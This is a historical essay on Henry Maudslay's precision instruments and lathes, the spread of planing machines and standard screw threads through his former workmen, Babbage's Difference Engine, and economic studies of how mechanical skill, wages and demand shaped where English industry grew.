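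Roe describes an instrument about 16 inches long with two flat jaws. The workman put the part against one jaw and turned the screw until the other jaw just touched it. According to Cantrell and Cookson, the screw had 100 threads to the inch. A disc on the screw carried 100 divisions, so turning it by one division moved the jaw a ten-thousandth of an inch. The instrument depended on both of Maudslay's specialities, since an uneven screw or a crooked jaw would have given a false reading.

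Such fine divisions do not guarantee equally accurate readings. The Science Museum Group's *Whitworth Measuring Machine* gives the accuracy of Maudslay's micrometer as six thousandths of an inch, or sixty divisions on the disc. An error that large would have made most of the scale useless.

In 1918 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's standards institute, tested the micrometer. Cantrell and Cookson quote a 1949 summary that reports "minute errors on small lengths" and attributes them to springiness in the instrument. If the frame gives slightly when the jaws close on a part, a workman who turns the screw harder gets a smaller reading. The summary still describes the instrument as extraordinarily accurate for its date. It gives no figures, but "minute" hardly fits an error of six thousandths of an inch, about twice the thickness of office paper.

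It is also uncertain which instrument survives. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Maudslay's Lord Chancellor bench micrometer*, suggests that the museum's small example may be a model for a larger machine, or one that Maudslay never finished.

Nasmyth thought that measuring even to a thousandth of an inch went "quite beyond all the requirements of engineering mechanism". The Henry Ford Museum's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* credits Maudslay's larger lathe with an accuracy of several thousandths of an inch. If both figures are right, Maudslay could measure errors many times smaller than those his lathes made, as a workshop must do to improve its machines. James Watt had made a bench micrometer by 1780, before Maudslay built his.

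### What Maudslay did not invent

Maudslay never claimed to have invented the slide rest, though many books say he did. Cantrell and Cookson trace a form of it to the fifteenth century. French turners used slide rests for ornamental work in the eighteenth century, and Dutch gun-boring machines at Woolwich Arsenal had them from the early 1780s, when Maudslay worked there as a boy. He made his own in 1794, for Bramah. Nasmyth did much to spread the legend, writing of Maudslay in 1841 that "to him we are certainly indebted for the slide rest". Joshua Field, Maudslay's business partner, said more carefully in 1848 that Maudslay had introduced its general use in his factory.

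The combination of slide rest, lead screw and change wheels also has earlier claimants. Roe mentions a report that Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, built a small lathe with all three in 1775, but Roe found no picture or description of it. The claim is plausible, because Grace's Guide counts Ramsden's screw-cutting machines for scientific instruments among the most sophisticated of their time. In 1793 Samuel Bentham, an engineer who later worked for the Navy, patented the idea of using gears to link the tool's advance to the rotation, but he included no drawings and nobody is known to have built it.

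The clockmaker Henry Hindley was cutting many different threads from one lead screw by changing the gears more than fifty years before Maudslay built his lathe, though Roe credits Maudslay alone with the idea. In 1741 Hindley showed his lathe to John Smeaton, who later designed the boring mill at Carron. Smeaton wrote that with its single screw and a set of wheels Hindley could cut threads "of every necessary degree of fineness". Hindley could also cut a left-handed thread by taking out one wheel. Around 1795 the French maker Senot also built a machine with change wheels, which could cut fairly large screws.

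Maudslay's claim to have invented the leather collar of the hydraulic press is disputed. Bramah patented the press in 1795. It pushed a plunger out of a cylinder with water at high pressure, but its hemp packing either leaked or gripped the plunger so tightly that it would not slide back. According to Nasmyth, Maudslay replaced the packing with a leather ring shaped like an upside-down U. The water pressed the edges of the leather against the plunger, and the leather loosened when the pressure fell. Like Thomas Newcomen's leather piston seal, the flexible ring made up for metal that did not fit perfectly. Nasmyth says Maudslay led him to understand that the idea was Maudslay's own, but an article of 1864 credited Benjamin Hick of Bolton, and a letter from Bramah's grandson also casts doubt on Nasmyth's version.

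### Why ordinary workshops waited

Clockmakers and instrument makers could cut screws on a lathe with change wheels by 1741, but ordinary engineering shops took up the practice only after 1800. Part of the delay came from the difficulty of making a large lathe accurate, because it needed long, straight guides that workmen had to file and scrape by hand. But instrument makers could already produce very accurate, if expensive, work, so a large part of the problem was whether anyone wanted to pay for that accuracy in a machine shop.

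Grace's Guide argues that limited demand held lathes back more than a lack of ability. A factory owner would buy a slide lathe only if it did the job more cheaply or better than a turner with a hand tool. The lathe still needed a man beside it, and a part such as a piston rod probably needed finishing by hand. According to the Science Museum Group's *Triangular Bar Lathe by H. Maudslay & Co., London, 1812-1820*, people before Maudslay used the slide rest almost entirely for ornamental turning, a hobby for the rich.

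Maudslay sold lathes of this kind to amateurs and small workshops. Cantrell and Cookson put the price at about £200, more than two and a half years' pay at Maudslay's old wage from Bramah. In 1832 a newspaper advertised one for £100 that had cost a gentleman £220.

Maudslay also took orders from industry and the Navy. From 1802 he built 45 machines for making ships' pulley blocks at Portsmouth Dockyard, to designs by Marc Brunel. His own factory also needed many screws. Workmen had been cutting most of them with file, chisel and hammer, so each nut fitted only its own bolt and the pairs had to be marked. Maudslay standardized the sizes in his shop and made sets of taps from six inches across down to watch sizes. Holtzapffel believed that Maudslay brought about nearly the whole change from accidental to systematic screw-making between 1800 and 1810. Holtzapffel was a lathe maker who admired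 him, but Grace's Guide also says there is little doubt that Maudslay deserves the credit for spreading screw-cutting lathes in industry.

By about 1830 Maudslay had also built lathes large enough for steam engine parts. Roe describes one with a turning plate nine feet across above a pit 20 feet deep. It could shape flywheel rims and bore cylinders up to ten feet wide. Maudslay's ordinary lathes remained slender, because he disliked using more metal than a job needed. The American engineer George Escol Sellers visited the works in 1832 and called the old screw-cutting lathe "the father of all lathes", but he complained that the lathes in the shop lacked "weight, strength and firmness".

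## Machine tools that made machine tools, 1814 to 1860

In 1810 Henry Maudslay and a few instrument makers could make very accurate metal parts, but at a high price. By 1860 an ordinary engineering firm could buy machines that made accurate parts cheaply. Men who had worked for Maudslay built many of these machines. The most important was the planing machine, which cut the long flat guides that other machine tools ran on.

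### The block machines at Portsmouth

A sailing warship needed hundreds of pulley blocks to work its sails and guns. A block is a wooden shell with a slot in which a grooved wheel turns on a pin. Marc Brunel, an engineer who had fled revolutionary France, designed machines to make blocks but needed a mechanic to build them. According to Cantrell and Cookson, another French émigré, who had admired Maudslay's screws, introduced the two men.

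Maudslay had working models of the block-making machines ready for the Admiralty in 1801 and took about six more years to build the full set. Each machine did one job. Saws cut the timber into pieces, and boring machines drilled them. A mortising machine then cut the slot with chisels that struck 110 to 150 times a minute. Other machines sawed off the corners, rounded the outside and cut a groove for the rope. A 32-horsepower steam engine drove them all. Smiles, in his chapter on Maudslay, writes that with the machines ten men did the work of 110, and that the dockyard could make 160,000 blocks a year.

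The machines had to be more accurate than the wooden blocks they made. At full speed the mortising machine made about 90,000 strokes in a ten-hour day, and a chisel in a loose guide would soon have wandered or broken. Maudslay built most of the machines entirely of metal, and many of them worked for nearly 150 years.

The models of Brunel's machines worked, the Navy wanted the blocks and the government was paying, yet Maudslay finished only about one machine every seven weeks. He could already make the parts accurately enough, but he needed more skilled men and better tools to work faster. According to an account of 1824, perhaps only one other workman in the kingdom could have built the machines so well.

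### The men who worked for Maudslay

Richard Roberts worked for Maudslay from 1814 to 1816, and Joseph Clement from about 1815 to 1817. According to *1856-1857*, a short biography from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, Joseph Whitworth came to London in May 1825. James Nasmyth arrived in 1829. Young mechanics often travelled from shop to shop after their first training, because the trade's knowledge advanced faster than anyone wrote it down. Roberts said that at Maudslay's he learned to use tools well, worked beside the best men and absorbed a "spirit of active contrivance".

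Maudslay also learned from the men who worked for him. Clement is supposed to have taught Maudslay's drawing office better methods, and Whitworth helped Maudslay solve a problem with planing. After Roberts and Whitworth left, Maudslay's firm bought machines from both and ran them beside its own.

Roberts moved to Manchester, where he made planing machines, looms and locomotives, and lost most of his money on unprofitable inventions. Clement set up in London and left about £12,000 when he died. Nasmyth opened a works near Manchester and made a fortune from locomotives and from his steam hammer, which used steam to lift a heavy block and then dropped it on hot iron. He stopped experimenting once the hammer was in production, and sold much the same machines from 1839 until he retired in 1856.

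Whitworth did the most to spread accurate work. According to the Science Museum Group's *Early pattern small Whitworth adjustable screw plate, and one Archimedean drill*, many of his techniques seem to have come from Maudslay, and his great contribution was to make accurate tools widely available. It also quotes a contemporary who called him "a monumental egotist", so his own accounts of his achievements should be read with some care.

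### How a planing machine works

A lathe makes round things. It can also cut a flat face, but only on work small enough for it to spin, and it cannot easily make a long flat strip such as the bed of another lathe. Workmen made such strips with chisel, file and scraper until engineers built the planing machine.

A workman bolts the iron to a table, which slides back and forth along straight guides on a heavy bed. An upright stands on each side of the bed, and a slide across the two uprights holds the cutting tool. As the table moves forward, the tool cuts a narrow straight strip from the iron. As the table returns, a hinged holder lets the tool swing up so that it does not drag. A screw then shifts the tool sideways by less than the width of the cut before the table moves forward again, so the cuts overlap and cover the whole surface. The workman can then lower the tool and take a finer cut.

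If x is the distance along the table's path and y the distance across it, the height of the finished surface is

height = f(x) + g(y).

The guides under the table determine f, and the cross slide determines g. If both are straight, the surface is flat. If the cross slide tilts to one side, the surface slopes but stays flat. The builder therefore needed straight guides more than perfect alignment between them. A twisted bed did more harm, because it made the table rock as it travelled and left a twisted surface.

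Like John Wilkinson's boring bar, the planing machine copied its own guides. A hump in the bed reappeared on everything the machine cut, including the bed of the next planing machine. To make that machine more accurate than the old one, a workman still had to find the hump with a surface plate and scrape it away, but he had only a few thousandths of an inch to remove instead of the whole rough skin of a casting.

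Whitworth's planing machine of 1842 did not waste the return stroke. According to the Science Museum Group, a rotating box turned the tool round at the end of each pass so that it cut in both directions. A moving belt drove the table, and shifting the belt from one pulley to another automatically reversed the table.

### Why it came so late

*Early Planing Machines*, on Grace's Guide, describes the planing machine's late arrival as puzzling, because lathes already had iron beds, straight guides and tools moved by screws. Roberts built the earliest surviving planing machine in 1817. He had to crank it and move the tool across by hand. It sold badly, and he recalled that "it was nine years before we made more than two".

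Accuracy was probably part of the problem. Roberts had no planing machine to make his own with, so he presumably shaped its long guides by hand. Builders may also have feared that a heavy table sliding back and forth would soon wear out its guides. In about 1825 Clement put the table of his machine on wheels, and as late as 1835 Whitworth patented a design in which the tool travelled on wheels over fixed work. The cutting tool also tended to dig into the iron if anything holding it was loose.

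But engineers had been planing metal on a smaller scale for decades. Cotton-spinning machines used iron rollers with shallow grooves along their length, and a fluting engine cut each groove with a straight stroke. Fluting engines appear in sale notices from 1786. A man who started at Matthew Murray's engine works in Leeds in 1814 remembered a planing machine there for steam-engine valves. Murray kept it locked in a small room where ordinary workmen could not see it. The secrecy must have slowed the spread of the idea, but the machine shows that a good workshop could build a small planing machine before Roberts did.

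Grace's Guide lists early makers and users of planing machines from orders, advertisements and sale notices. It has fifteen entries for the six years from 1829 to 1834, and sixteen for 1838 alone. Many entries are dated by the auction at which a failed firm sold its machines, so some of the jump reflects the depression that began in the late 1830s. Even so, planing machines were rare before then. Clement charged a premium for planing work for more than ten years from about 1825, so some customers did want the accuracy, but they sent him their work and few bought a machine.

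### The price of a flat surface

In an address to engineers in the 1850s, Whitworth said that the labour of making a cast-iron surface true by chisel and file had cost 12 shillings a square foot thirty years earlier, and that a planing machine now did it for less than a penny. Grace's Guide reprints a summary of the address.

The cost fell by a factor of more than 140. Assuming a sixty-hour week, 12 shillings would pay for 24 hours of work at the 30 shillings a week that Maudslay had earned as a foreman. A lathe bed with six square feet of flat surface would have cost £3 12s. to finish by hand and less than sixpence by machine.

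Whitworth's figure of a penny a square foot is plausible, but only just. Large French planing machines of the time cut at about 13 feet a minute. With cuts a sixteenth of an inch apart, a machine needs 192 passes to plane a square foot. If it cuts in both directions, that takes about 15 minutes, which costs a penny-halfpenny in wages for a man on 30 shillings a week. A lower-paid attendant, a man who looked after two machines, or a wider cut would bring the cost under a penny. Whitworth, who sold planing machines, counted only labour and left out the machine, the coal and the repairs.

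Few other jobs became cheaper so quickly. Maudslay's machine for punching rivet holes cut the cost of preparing the plates for a ship's water tank from seven shillings to ninepence, or to about a ninth. Whitworth said the price of a piece of printed cotton cloth had fallen to about an eighth of its earlier level.

Cheap flat surfaces probably changed the shape of machine tools as well. Grace's Guide notes that James Fox of Derby, Roberts and Whitworth moved from Maudslay's slender bars and frames to heavy box-shaped beds. A heavy bed bends less under the cut, and a planing machine could finish its broad guides at little cost.

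### Measuring to a millionth of an inch

Whitworth also built machines that compared lengths by touch. From 1840 he promoted "end measurement", in which a workman measures a bar between two flat faces instead of judging marks on a ruler by eye. According to Grace's Guide, a machine he showed at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had a theoretical resolution of a millionth of an inch.

The machine reached that figure through gearing. Its screw had 20 threads to the inch, so one turn moved the measuring face a twentieth of an inch. A wheel with 200 teeth turned the screw, and a second screw moved that wheel one tooth at a time. The handwheel on the second screw had 250 divisions. One division therefore moved the face by

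1 ÷ (20 × 200 × 250) = one millionth of an inch.

Whitworth detected contact by putting a small steel plate between the bar and the measuring face. Friction held the plate up when the pressure was just enough, and the plate slipped down when he turned the wheel back slightly. This removed most of the uncertainty about how hard the workman had turned the screw, which had troubled users of Maudslay's micrometer.

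The machine could show which of two bars was longer to a millionth of an inch, but it could not measure the true length of either bar that precisely. Steel expands by about six millionths of its length for each degree Fahrenheit, so warming a one-inch bar by a sixth of a degree lengthens it by about a millionth of an inch. Two bars lying side by side at the same temperature expand together, so they can still be compared. That was enough for copying a standard gauge, a block or plug of known size that a workman fits against a part to check it. One workshop could then work to a size that another had set.

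### The standard screw thread

Engineers who repaired other firms' engines had to keep many sets of taps and dies, because each maker chose his own threads. In his 1841 paper *On an uniform System of Screw Threads*, Whitworth argued that calculation could not settle which thread was best. A bolt has to hold tightly, resist breaking and last a long time, and a thread that is good for one of these may be bad for another. Any standard would be partly arbitrary, so he proposed an average of the threads that the leading engineers already used.

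Whitworth's firm collected bolts from the main workshops in England and worked out the average number of threads to the inch at three diameters. It then chose thread counts for the diameters in between to fit these averages, avoiding awkward fractions. The depth of the threads varied even more than their spacing. The sides of the thread met at an average angle of about 55 degrees, so Whitworth used 55 degrees for every size.

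A sharp thread with sides at 55 degrees to each other would be 0.96 times as deep as the distance from one thread to the next. Whitworth rounded off a sixth of that depth at the top and a sixth at the bottom, which left a depth of 0.64 times the distance between threads, or 0.08 inches at eight threads to the inch.

The engineers who discussed the paper credited Maudslay with first trying to make threads uniform. One of them, Samuel Seaward, liked Whitworth's plan but thought that old firms would find it hard to adopt because they already owned so many taps and dies. A firm gained little by changing until its customers and repairers had changed too. A good workshop of 1841 could cut any thread Whitworth chose, so accuracy did not hold the standard back.

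The Institution of Mechanical Engineers says that Whitworth's threads were in universal use by 1858 and became official in 1880. That can be true only of Britain, because many American workshops adopted a different, 60-degree thread, which William Sellers of Philadelphia proposed in 1864. The institution also reports that several firms together built 90 gunboat engines in 90 days for the Crimean War because they all used Whitworth's gauges. This is strong evidence that separate workshops could make parts to the same sizes, though the institution had reason to praise Whitworth, its former president.

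### Engines, tools and better tools

Historians often describe a loop in which steam engines drove machine tools, and machine tools made better engines and better machine tools. Some of these links have much better evidence than others.

Steam power made machine tools faster and cheaper to run, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate. In 1806 men still cranked big wheels to turn the large lathes in Maudslay's works. At Portsmouth a steam engine drove the block machines, and between 1815 and 1825 Maudslay installed three engines of his own design at his Lambeth works. But Roberts and Clement built their first planing machines to run by hand.

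Machine tools also made engine parts. In about 1819 John Farey wrote that Maudslay had many lathes in constant use for steam engines and other machinery. The locomotive builders Robert Stephenson and Company had a planing machine by 1829, and R. and W. Hawthorn had one by 1832. The railway works at Crewe reputedly used one of Whitworth's 1842 machines to make the guides that hold a locomotive's axles in place. The large coal savings in Cornwall came mostly from high-pressure steam and insulation, so better tools probably did more to make engines cheaper and more numerous than to reduce the fuel they used.

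Nobody doubts that machine tools made other machine tools, but there is less evidence that they made better ones. The West Point Foundry in New York imported an English planing machine and made casting patterns from it. Another American works bought a set of the castings, assembled its own machine and started it in about 1836. An American engineer also told a story about Thurston and Green of Providence, Rhode Island. A planing machine from England had sat uncollected for some time on a dock below their shop, so they took a patternmaker down, measured every part and built a copy.

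These stories are about copied designs. Showing that accuracy also improved would require measurements of several machines, each made on the one before. Maudslay's methods of correcting screws and scraping flat plates are better evidence that a workshop could make parts more accurate than its own tools.

### Did Maudslay's methods avoid a bottleneck?

John Cantrell, in his chapter on Maudslay in Cantrell and Cookson, argues that textiles, transport and iron all needed large numbers of cheap, accurate and reliable machines. In his view, Maudslay's methods prevented a bottleneck in making them, which allowed British manufacturing to flourish for much of the century.

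Whitworth's figures help show how large such a bottleneck could have been. If each square foot of true surface took 24 hours, a works that needed 1,000 square feet a year would have needed about eight skilled men filing full time. A planing machine could cut the same area in about 250 hours. Once Britain was building railways, hand filing could hardly have kept up with demand, except at a much higher price.

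However, planing machines were rare until the late 1830s, and British industry had already been growing for decades by then, so the price of flat surfaces can't have held it back very much. In 1825 the London engineer John Martineau said that if orders suddenly rose, he would hire watchmakers and instrument makers, who could do much of the work in an engineering factory after a little practice. London therefore had more skilled workers to spare than we would expect if skill had been a bottleneck.

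Maudslay himself sometimes had too few customers to keep his workshops busy. His firm's profits fell from £5,520 in 1814 to £2,100 in 1815, when the war with France ended. He showed his deserted workshops and rusty tools to a young man who wanted an apprenticeship, and said, "The Government no longer gives me work". Profits recovered to £6,938 in 1816.

Demand also helps explain why metal machine tools came so late. A. P. Woolrich points out in another chapter of the same book that an iron lathe in the 1770s would have made later machine tools much cheaper. But the first one would have taken a huge amount of chipping, filing and scraping, and nobody could be sure of selling enough work to pay for it.

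These methods also had sources other than Maudslay. Fox was advertising lathes and fluting engines in 1787, when Maudslay was a boy at Woolwich Arsenal. By 1829 Fox offered planing machines with beds up to 40 feet long, and he was probably the most successful early maker of them. Cantrell acknowledges Fox and Murray as successful inventors. Without Maudslay, British workshops would probably have reached similar methods some years later, perhaps through Derby and Leeds.

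### How solutions moved between trades

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave a broader explanation in a 1963 article on American machine-tool makers between 1840 and 1910. He pointed out that guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars looked very different but their makers used the same few operations, such as turning, boring, drilling, planing and grinding. They therefore had the same problems, including how to guide a tool, feed it steadily, reduce friction and keep the cutting edge from overheating. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence".

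A firm that made only machine tools could solve a problem for one customer and sell the solution to customers in other trades. One example is the universal milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating toothed cutter. During the American Civil War, workmen at a musket maker in Providence were filing the spiral grooves in drills by hand. Joseph Brown, of the toolmakers Brown and Sharpe, designed a machine to cut the grooves. It could do many other jobs, and the firm sold it to makers of hardware, sewing machines and other goods.

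British workshops had done something similar earlier. Fox made fluting engines for cotton mills before he made planing machines, and his planing machines reversed their tables in much the same way as a fluting engine that a visitor saw in Leeds in 1803. The cotton trade had already paid for some of the ideas that engine builders later used.

Rosenberg gives demand a larger role than simple accounts based on accuracy do. A specialist toolmaker can survive only if enough industries buy from him. Until then, a factory has to make its own tools, and what it learns tends to stay inside, as with the machine Murray kept in a locked room. Roberts's two planing machines in nine years suggest that Britain had not reached that point in the early 1820s.

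### Babbage's Difference Engine

Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a calculating machine, is a common example of an idea too early for the workshops of its day. Babbage, an English mathematician, wanted it to replace the error-filled printed tables that navigators and astronomers used. The government paid for it from 1823, and Clement made the parts. Whitworth worked on it while Clement employed him, according to Research Press' *The Mechanical Genius and Works of the late Sir Joseph Whitworth*.

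The machine needed only to add. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the last. The machine could find the next square by adding 2 to 7, then adding the result, 9, to 16 to make 25. Longer chains of differences can produce much more complicated tables. The position of a toothed wheel represented each digit, and a column of wheels held a number.

A wheel did not have to stop at exactly the right angle, because Babbage included wedges that pushed it into place. But the full design had about 25,000 parts, thousands of them nearly identical, and one bad part could jam the rest. In 1832 Clement finished a section of the calculating mechanism, about a seventh of the whole, and it worked.

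Work on the Difference Engine stopped in 1833. Babbage wanted to move it to a new workshop near his house, and Clement asked for compensation for splitting his business. They also quarrelled over Clement's bills, and when Babbage would no longer pay them until the Treasury's money arrived, Clement dismissed his men. The government had spent about £17,000 by the time it gave up the project in 1842, enough to buy 85 of Maudslay's £200 lathes. Cookson notes that Clement was always anxious to get what he thought Babbage and others owed him.

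The Science Museum later tested whether the accuracy of the parts had been Babbage's obstacle. By 1991 its engineers had built the calculating part of Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed in the late 1840s, and it worked. They limited the parts to the accuracy they thought Clement could have achieved, judging partly from parts he had made.

The museum's engine is good evidence that Babbage could have had accurate enough parts, but it does not show that he could have afforded them. It was a later, simpler design with only about 4,000 parts in its calculating section. The museum could also make hundreds of identical pieces on modern machines, while Clement's men had to do much of the fitting by hand. The museum's builders had to correct mistakes in Babbage's drawings and spent months adjusting the engine, and he might have run out of money at that stage too.

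These objections don't apply to Clement's working section of 1832, which he made with his own tools. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz read Dionysius Lardner's account of Babbage's difference engine, and by 1843 he and his son Edvard also had a simpler one working. In 1853 they finished a larger engine, which needed careful handling but calculated and printed tables. An American observatory bought it and the British government ordered one copy, but there were no other buyers.

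## Mechanical skill and industrial growth across English counties

Henry Maudslay's workshop and the men who worked there show what a few skilled mechanics could do, and statistics can test whether places with more skilled metalworkers industrialised more. England suits this test because the north overtook the south economically. In the 1760s farm labourers earned more in the south than in the north. By the 1830s northern counties had moved from the bottom quarter of the wage rankings to the top, and the textile districts of Lancashire and West Yorkshire had as much labour income as London.

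In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared England's 41 counties and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skill high. The figures below come from their 2020 working paper of the same title.

In their explanation, canals and better roads made food cheaper to move, and road freight charges fell by about 40 per cent between 1750 and 1820. Counties with poor soil could now buy grain from elsewhere, so their labourers moved from farming into manufacturing. This raised the earnings of the skilled men who worked alongside them, and those men could then pay for better apprenticeships for their sons. In many districts the labourers made nails or coarse cloth, which taught few useful skills. Around Liverpool, Birmingham and Sheffield, men made watches, locks, guns, tools and steel, and those with these skills could also learn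 to build machines.

### Counting mechanics who had grown old

No census recorded occupations in the 1790s, so Kelly and colleagues used the 1851 census, which gave each man's age, trade and county of birth. For each county, they calculated the share of men in their sixties born there who were mechanics or toolmakers. Most boys started an apprenticeship at about 14, and these men reached that age between about 1795 and 1805, so the measure runs a little later than the "1790s" label Kelly and colleagues give it.

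They measured wages by the pay of farm labourers in the 1760s, and industrial growth by the share of men over 20 who worked in textiles in 1831. They repeated the test with men in their twenties in 1851. Counting only men is a drawback, because the mills also employed many women and children.

For 1831 the estimates come to roughly

textile share = constant × skill^2.0 × wage^−6.1 × market^0.8

where "market" stands for the income of all the counties, with nearby ones counting for more. A county with 10 per cent more mechanics than another, but otherwise the same, would have had about 21 per cent more of its men in textiles. A county with wages 10 per cent higher would have had about 44 per cent fewer. Together with latitude, which the authors added in case some other difference between north and south was at work, these variables account for 70 per cent of the variation between counties.

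The sample is only 41 counties, and the margins of error are wide. The exponent for skill could plausibly be between 1 and 3, and the exponent for wages between about −2 and −10. But neither range includes zero, and the results for 1851 are similar, though somewhat smaller.

Gloucestershire dominated the English woollen trade in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics, and by 1851 its industry had fallen far behind. West Yorkshire had plenty of mechanics and took over the trade. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrialising counties and by 15 to 25 per cent in the farming ones, while prices rose by about half. Labourers in the industrial counties could therefore buy about a quarter more, and those in the farming counties about a fifth less.

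In the same test, mechanical skill made no difference to where the food, clothing, shoe and woodworking trades settled, all of which had barely mechanised by 1851. If the number of mechanics had only reflected a county's general prosperity, it should have predicted the location of some of these trades too.

### What explained little

Kelly and colleagues then added seven more variables: nearness to coal, water power, literacy, banks, lawyers, booksellers and population density in 1700. These raised the share of variation explained only from 70.1 to 71.5 per cent. Coal made little difference because early spinning machines needed little power and mostly got it from water. The lack of any effect from banks fits poorly with the idea that industry grew where owners could easily borrow to replace workers with machines.

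The estimate for literacy, measured by the share of convicts who could read and write, is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of skill, whether positive or negative.

### Did the mills create the mechanics?

Cotton mills needed mechanics, so the mills might have produced the skill rather than the skill producing the mills. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of the best clockmakers and instrument makers away from London. Counting men by county of birth corrects for those who moved as adults, but not for Lancashire boys who became mechanics because a mill had opened nearby.

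To get round this, Kelly and colleagues needed something that affected the supply of mechanics but had no other connection with cotton mills. They chose the fee that families paid to apprentice a son to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780, which was lower where many masters competed for apprentices. They used the fees to predict how many mechanics each county should have had. The predicted numbers explained textile employment, and the exponent for skill rose from 2.1 to 3.2.

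*The Last Crusade*, an online review, finds this rise odd, because if the mills had been creating mechanics, removing that effect should have made the estimate smaller. A harmless explanation is that counting old men in 1851 is a crude measure of skill, and crude measures tend to make an effect look weaker than it is. The new estimate's range of uncertainty also includes the old estimate. However, the fee does not predict skill very strongly. Its estimated effect is about 2.7 times its margin of error, and economists usually want a ratio above 3.

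The reviewer's main objection is harder to answer. The number of watchmakers in a county may itself have depended on early textile growth, or on whatever caused that growth. Berg and Hudson, replying to an earlier version of Mokyr's argument, suggest one such cause: manufacturers developed adaptable skills by making goods for African, Caribbean and North American buyers. Lancashire had both the largest group of watchmakers outside London and a major Atlantic port in Liverpool, so it is hard to separate the effects of watchmaking skills and Atlantic trade using the county figures.

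*Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* presents evidence that the supply of skilled workers responded to demand. This was an advantage for Britain, but it also means that a large number of mechanics is partly a result of industry. Skill and textile growth probably reinforced each other, and 41 counties are too few to determine how much each contributed.

### Millwrights and the mills of 1086

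A much older cause would be safer from this objection. In *The Wheels of Change*, Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021) started from the watermills listed in Domesday Book, the 1086 survey of England. They propose that mills needed wrights, the carpenters who built and repaired waterwheels and gearing, and that wrights trained more wrights for centuries. Eighteenth-century industry could not have influenced where mills stood in 1086.

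Mokyr and colleagues counted wrights using records of the tax that masters paid on apprentices between 1710 and 1750. Each extra mill per 10,000 people in 1086 was associated with 0.14 more wright apprentices per 10,000 people in that period. Districts with more medieval mills also had more textile and iron making just before the Industrial Revolution, and they estimate that wrights account for 30 to 70 per cent of that link.

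Fast streams could explain both the mills and the industry. The study controls for many geographical differences and uses two events to separate the effect of the wrights from that of the landscape. After the Black Death, people abandoned some mills, and few of these were ever restored, although the streams were still there. Makers of worsted, a cloth that did not need water-powered pounding to thicken it, worked away from the old mill districts until about 1750. When their machinery became more complicated, they moved to those districts, probably to find wrights, since they made little use of the mills themselves.

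Mokyr and colleagues say that the study does not directly explain where the Industrial Revolution happened, because it stops at 1750. Millwrights of that time were mainly carpenters, and making wooden gearing is very different from making an accurate iron cylinder. But Rennie trained as a millwright, and Peter Ewart, who designed Boulton and Watt's boring mill, was both a millwright and an engineer.

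### Practical mathematics

*Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022), by Kelly and Ó Gráda, gives ideas a larger role. It points to the people who linked science and craft by teaching applied mathematics, writing textbooks or making instruments for navigators, surveyors and bookkeepers. Historians often ask whether science or craft produced the new machines, which treats the two as separate.

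They argue that this trade helped industry in two ways. It gave Britain many instrument makers and watchmakers who could build complicated machinery. The machine tools of the 1820s and 1830s also used methods of exact measurement that instrument makers had developed for navigation and astronomy. Maudslay's career fits this argument well, since an instrument maker's microscopes exposed the faults in his screws and astronomers wanted the best screw he ever made. The useful knowledge was how to find a small error, which depends more on geometry and patience than on any theory of steam.

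The county figures offer less support for the role of watchmakers. Kelly and colleagues found that the number of watchmakers, locksmiths and gunsmiths explained little on its own. They argue that many men who had learned from watch-tool makers were calling themselves machine builders by 1851. This is plausible, and the history of the spinning frame supports it. Richard Arkwright built his with the help of a watchmaker, and of a smith and a watch-tool maker borrowed from an instrument maker in Warrington. In 1799 one textile mill's insurance policy valued its machinery, listed as "clockmaker's work", at £950 and its power supply, listed as "millwright's work", at £350.

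France's mathematicians were at least as good as Britain's, and Gaspard de Prony's 1790 engineering textbook had a better chapter on steam engines than anything in English. In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr (2021) argues that Britain's advantage was a skilled elite, perhaps 2 per cent of the labour force, who could turn designs into working machines. He contrasts Maudslay with the Frenchman Senot, who designed a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay did but was forgotten. Mokyr writes that nobody built Senot's lathe, though other histories describe a working machine.

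Materials were also part of the difference, because even a skilled workman cannot do accurate work with a bad file. French steel was so poor that workshops there depended on British files, and the French government repeatedly tried and failed to make equally good ones.

### Robert Allen's case for wages and coal

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks that demand for inventions deserves more credit. His book *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, which The Roots of Progress summarises, argues that people adopted major inventions when and where prices made them a good investment. A machine pays if

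wages saved > cost of fuel + cost of the machine.

High wages increase the savings from a machine that replaces labour, and cheap coal lowers the cost of running it, so the same machine could be worth buying in Britain but not in France. The argument also applies to inventing, because inventors have little reason to spend years perfecting a machine that will not sell. British engineers then improved the machines until they were also profitable in countries with lower wages and more expensive fuel. Thomas Newcomen's engine fits this account well, since it burned coal inefficiently and sold best to collieries, which had coal to spare.

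In *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution*, Allen (2015) also uses the theory to explain the timing. Women's wages rose around 1700, which made spinning machines much more profitable.

Other historians dispute Allen's wage figures. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, argues that the day rates Allen used for London were not what workers received, and that English pay was no higher than elsewhere in Europe. Humphries and Schneider, in *Wages at the wheel*, find that hand spinners earned little even compared with other women, and that their pay did not change in a way that would explain the spinning jenny. Allen replied that they had relied too much on part-time and low-quality workers. They answered that his evidence on spinners' pay was weak.

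Kelly and colleagues accept that English labourers earned more than French ones but say the English also ate better and did more work. If a man earns a third more and produces a third more, each piece of work costs the same. Highly skilled men, however, earned less in England than in France, and some moved to France for higher pay. An early draft of Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda's *Precocious Albion* adds that gas lighting and the marine chronometer were new products, so the wish to save labour can hardly explain them.

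The strong negative effect of wages in the county study does not directly refute Allen, because the study compares English counties such as Lancashire and Kent, while he compares Britain with France. A Lancashire labourer could be cheap by English standards and still expensive by French ones. Similarly, if coal was cheap across most of England, it could explain why England industrialised before France, but not why one county did so before another. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Allen's full model has many causes, of which high wages are only the most distinctive. He still doubts the model, because Britons were inventing things in too many trades for prices and markets to be the whole reason.

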